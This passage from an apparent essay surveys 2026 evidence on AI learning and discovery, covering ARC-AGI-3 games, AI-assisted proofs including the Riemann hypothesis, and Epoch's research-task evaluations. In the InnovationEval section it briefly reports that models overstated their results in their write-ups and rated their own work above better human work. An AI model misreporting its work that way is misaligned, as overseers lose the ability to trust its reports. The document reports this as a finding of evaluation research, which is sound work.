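Another test suggests that the choice of practice matters for models, as it did for KataGo. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model had an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, and could test it against existing programs. Across nine models, the number of practice games against the seven strongest opponents best predicted the final score. GPT-6 Astra, which came first, began practising against those opponents while its program was still losing to them. This doesn't prove that harder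 practice caused the better results, since stronger models may also choose opponents more sensibly, and Claude Fable 5.1 did fairly well after practising almost entirely against weak opponents. Astra's programs won only 7 per cent of games against the three best human-written programs, though an hour is very little time to write a StarCraft program.

### Learning a game without instructions

François Chollet argues that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a person or program learns, because developers can give a program almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his ARC tests, describes this efficiency as the rate at which a learner turns information from its surroundings into a working strategy. A person who works out a new game in 40 moves has learned it more efficiently than a program that needs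 4 million, even if both end up playing equally well.

The foundation applied this idea in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a collection of small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require no language or cultural knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and their movement. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many the player completes and how many actions that takes.

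About 500 members of the public tried the ARC-AGI-3 games before the launch. ARC Prize often says that humans can solve every game, which does not mean that every person can. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 9 of 13 players finished every level of one game, but only 2 of 12 finished another. The standard for efficiency is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

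Models did extremely badly at first. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post published shortly after the benchmark's launch in March 2026, gives GPT-5.5's score as 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7's as 0.18 per cent. Researchers could get much higher scores by building software around a model for a particular game, but the software did not help on unfamiliar games. The Decoder reports that, with such software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Chollet objected that ordinary people need no help designed for the task, so a generally intelligent system should not need it either.

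ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model then reached 99.9 per cent on a set of games that the foundation does not publish, and that its score depended heavily on how much it could remember. In the foundation's standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

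| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When run at maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. The foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and it now accepts that this was wrong. Astra's notes contain compact rules for how each game works, which look more like a model of the game than a stored sequence of moves.

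Astra solved nearly all of the newly designed games with hidden rules, and it needed less experience of each game than people did. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can handle only situations close to their training examples. Success at such games should be the hardest kind to explain with Ruthenis's template account.

It does not show that Astra is a more efficient learner overall. Chollet's definition counts prior experience as well as practice during the test, and Astra's prior experience includes far more text than any person could read. OpenAI may also have trained it on the published games, or on thousands of similar ones. DeepMind's AdA, described earlier, adapted to new tasks at human speed after that kind of training, but only within one family of simulated worlds. Counting actions also leaves out how much a model thinks between moves. The best run on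 the unpublished games cost about $19,000, while people received about $13 per game they tried.

The foundation calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of human-level general intelligence. The games are small and deterministic, and each has a definite goal. A better test would compare Astra's first attempts with people's in a new kind of environment that nobody had published in any form.

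### New answers in mathematics

Quick learning can still produce a result that many people already know. A proof of an open problem cannot have been copied if nobody had written it down before. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that a model had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions turned out to be in the literature already.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced a new result on another Erdős problem. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and tilting the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. For large *n*, a square grid with the right spacing works well. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65 steps. Scaling the grid to make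 that distance one unit gives about 8*n* pairs. Some larger numbers can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways, so the number of pairs in the best grids grows slightly faster than *n*.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better than the grid, meaning that for any fixed *ε* above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1 + *ε*) once *n* was large enough. The model disproved this by finding arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit for some fixed *ε*. The technology site Tech Jack Solutions points out that the model did not find the exact rate at which the maximum grows, which is still unknown. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. They included Thomas Bloom, who had exposed the mistake in October 2025.

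The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, fell in July. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, such as

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*)

This map is easy to reverse, because *x* is the first output minus the square of the second. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses it.

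Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables. The two-variable case is still open. The counterexample is only 216 characters long, and other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning (Roytburg 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. With an alphabet of only 20 symbols, there are about 10^281 strings of 216 characters, so Claude must have narrowed the search greatly.

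### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Under the hypothesis, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This would limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

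AI systems had made partial progress earlier in the year. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but, drawing on decades of earlier research, had raised the minimum proportion of zeros known to satisfy it from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved open problems. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that every relevant zero lies within ⅜ of the expected line.

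The final proof is a program of 17.4 million lines, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote it with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed that the program proves the right statement, rebuilt it independently and ran it through several checking programs. The organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which applies to primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

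Accounts of Alpöge's part differ in emphasis. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) describes it as "judicious and patient prompting". *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge gives himself a larger role. He says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards a comparable setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude's suggestions included the number of times to repeat a key construction, which determined whether the argument would work.

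The work shows what an expert and a model can do together, so we can't tell from it what the model would have done alone. Claude's failure in August is only a rough comparison, because Alpöge may have used a better model in November and could build on new results from October.

### Recombined techniques

In 1969, the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof of a version of the hypothesis for certain curves, and Alpöge calls the new proof a descendant of Stepanov's. Stepanov's method relies on counting how many times a zero is repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. The new proof replaces that count with Claude's repeated construction, a chain of what number theorists call theta lifts.

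In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared the structure of five proofs written in Lean. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields of mathematics, effectively 12 of 35. It also had the highest share of links between steps from different fields, at 29 per cent. These figures are rough because Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically, mostly by the names of files and results. He also says that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof.

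As far as anyone can tell, Claude only recombined existing techniques, but this is a weak objection because people make most of their discoveries the same way. Zador recalls Tao saying in March that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. Claude and Alpöge may have found such a connection. A template would not be enough, because someone still has to discover which techniques fit together and adapt them where they don't.

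A stronger objection is that search can make up for poor judgement. Zador compares the proof with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining far more moves than a person could. If a model finds a missing step in only one attempt in 10,000, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once in 30,000 attempts. Lean would accept the successful attempt and reject the rest, so the result would be as certain as if the model had found it immediately. A new theorem proves that the model can reach the answer, but is little evidence of how often it goes wrong on the way. The Jacobian search space is too large for luck and speed to be enough, but a good sense of where to search, combined with a great deal of checked trial and error, might be.

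The successes also come without a list of failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence in this respect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people had long named this problem as a warning sign of very capable AI, so nobody can say that Anthropic picked it afterwards because it was easy.

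Some critics deny that the proof shows any understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight they can share. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard says "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). But a proof that people don't yet understand may still contain ideas they can understand later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked OpenAI's proof of the weaker statement, and that one of them called its implications "staggering". Alpöge expects others to shorten his proof a great deal.

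A shorter proof would help to show how Claude found the original. If the original rests on a few general ideas used throughout, that would suggest Claude had learned something like a principle. If it consists of thousands of unrelated special cases, it would be better explained by a large store of templates.

### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse at a research task in their own field. In InnovationEval, Epoch asks a model to invent a way of training neural networks that works as well as one that human researchers recently discovered. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) gives the results. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and Epoch measured how much of the human method's improvement they achieved:

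share of the gain = (model's result − starting result) / (human result − starting result)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement over the starting method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Neither model had seen the human method. If the starting method scored 50 and the human method scored 60, the models would have reached 51.5 and 50.2. Both overstated their results when they wrote them up.

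Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Because they already had information about the human method, their improvement does not show that they are more inventive. Their remaining shortfall shows that a model can have information about an idea without making full use of it.

This task has a numerical score, so a lack of checking cannot explain the failure. But each experiment takes time and money, while a model working on a proof can test many small steps cheaply. A training method can also appear to work in a small experiment and fail in a larger one. Epoch tested only one invention, which human researchers had found after an unknown number of failed ideas. A fair comparison with humans would give several researchers the same starting point, budget and deadline, and many of them would probably fall short too.

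### Work without an answer key

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch also tested six models on work from its own staff. Its researchers graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

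Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. The models were weaker at research, where they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

This last fault helps explain why the same generation of models can prove famous theorems. In mathematics, a model can use Lean to check which of its attempts succeeded. On an open-ended report, it has to judge its own work, and if it rates its own inferior version higher, making more attempts won't help much. The study covers one organisation's tasks, and the graders judged the results by their own preferences, so other employers might have been more satisfied. But the tasks come from actual work, so they are better evidence about jobs than puzzles are.

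In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Epoch's results are evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Measuring a trend would require testing successive models on both kinds of task by the same standards. Open-ended performance could be improving steadily while performance in mathematics improves even faster.

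RLVR can only train models on answers that a program can check, which gives developers reason to expect such a gap. But this does not fully explain it. EBR-bench and InnovationEval both produce exact scores, yet models learned nothing from practice on one until recently and still do badly on the other. On both, a model must make a long series of decisions before the score shows whether its approach was good. How quickly a model gets feedback, and how much work it must do first, may therefore matter as much as whether the answer is checkable.

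Researchers could test why a model's open-ended reports fall short of a professional standard by giving it an expert's assessment after every draft and comparing its progress with that of a model that receives no assessment. If frequent feedback brought the reports up to that standard, the model would mainly lack a way to judge its work. If the reports stayed poor, it would lack some of the skills as well.

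### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of discovery that would rule out copied answers. According to *'It's Soon'*, an October 2026 article in The Free Press Journal, he would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the raw material was available by then. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein had also calculated in 1911 that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by an angle of

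2*GM* / (*c*²*R*)

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. This comes to about 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity doubles it to 1.75. A model that only repeated the 1911 paper would therefore give half the right answer, while one that had found the full theory should get both the starlight and Mercury right.

The training text would need careful filtering, because a modern preface or a wrongly dated book could reveal the theory. Researchers who know the answer could also steer the model towards it with their questions, as an expert can steer a search for a proof.

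Researchers have already built models with historical cutoffs, but for purposes other than testing whether a model can discover new physics. A team from the University of Zurich and elsewhere trained Ranke-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, on 80 billion tokens of old text, with separate versions for cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. They want historians and social scientists to be able to question a model that has no information about events after its cutoff.

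Ranke-4B also shows a practical problem with Hassabis's test. Its training text contains 80 billion tokens, about half a per cent as many as Llama 3.1's. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that suits a model of about 4 billion weights, roughly a thousandth of Patel's estimate for the leading models. A model trained on so little text might fail to derive general relativity because it was too small, although Einstein derived it with far less text.

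Success would be very impressive, but the model might still have recombined existing ideas, since Einstein himself joined a physical idea to mathematics that others had developed. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too. Researchers would learn more by testing models on discoveries of varying difficulty, which could show how far beyond its training text a model can get and whether more training takes it further. One such discovery is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which explained a formula, known since 1885, for the colours of light that hydrogen emits.
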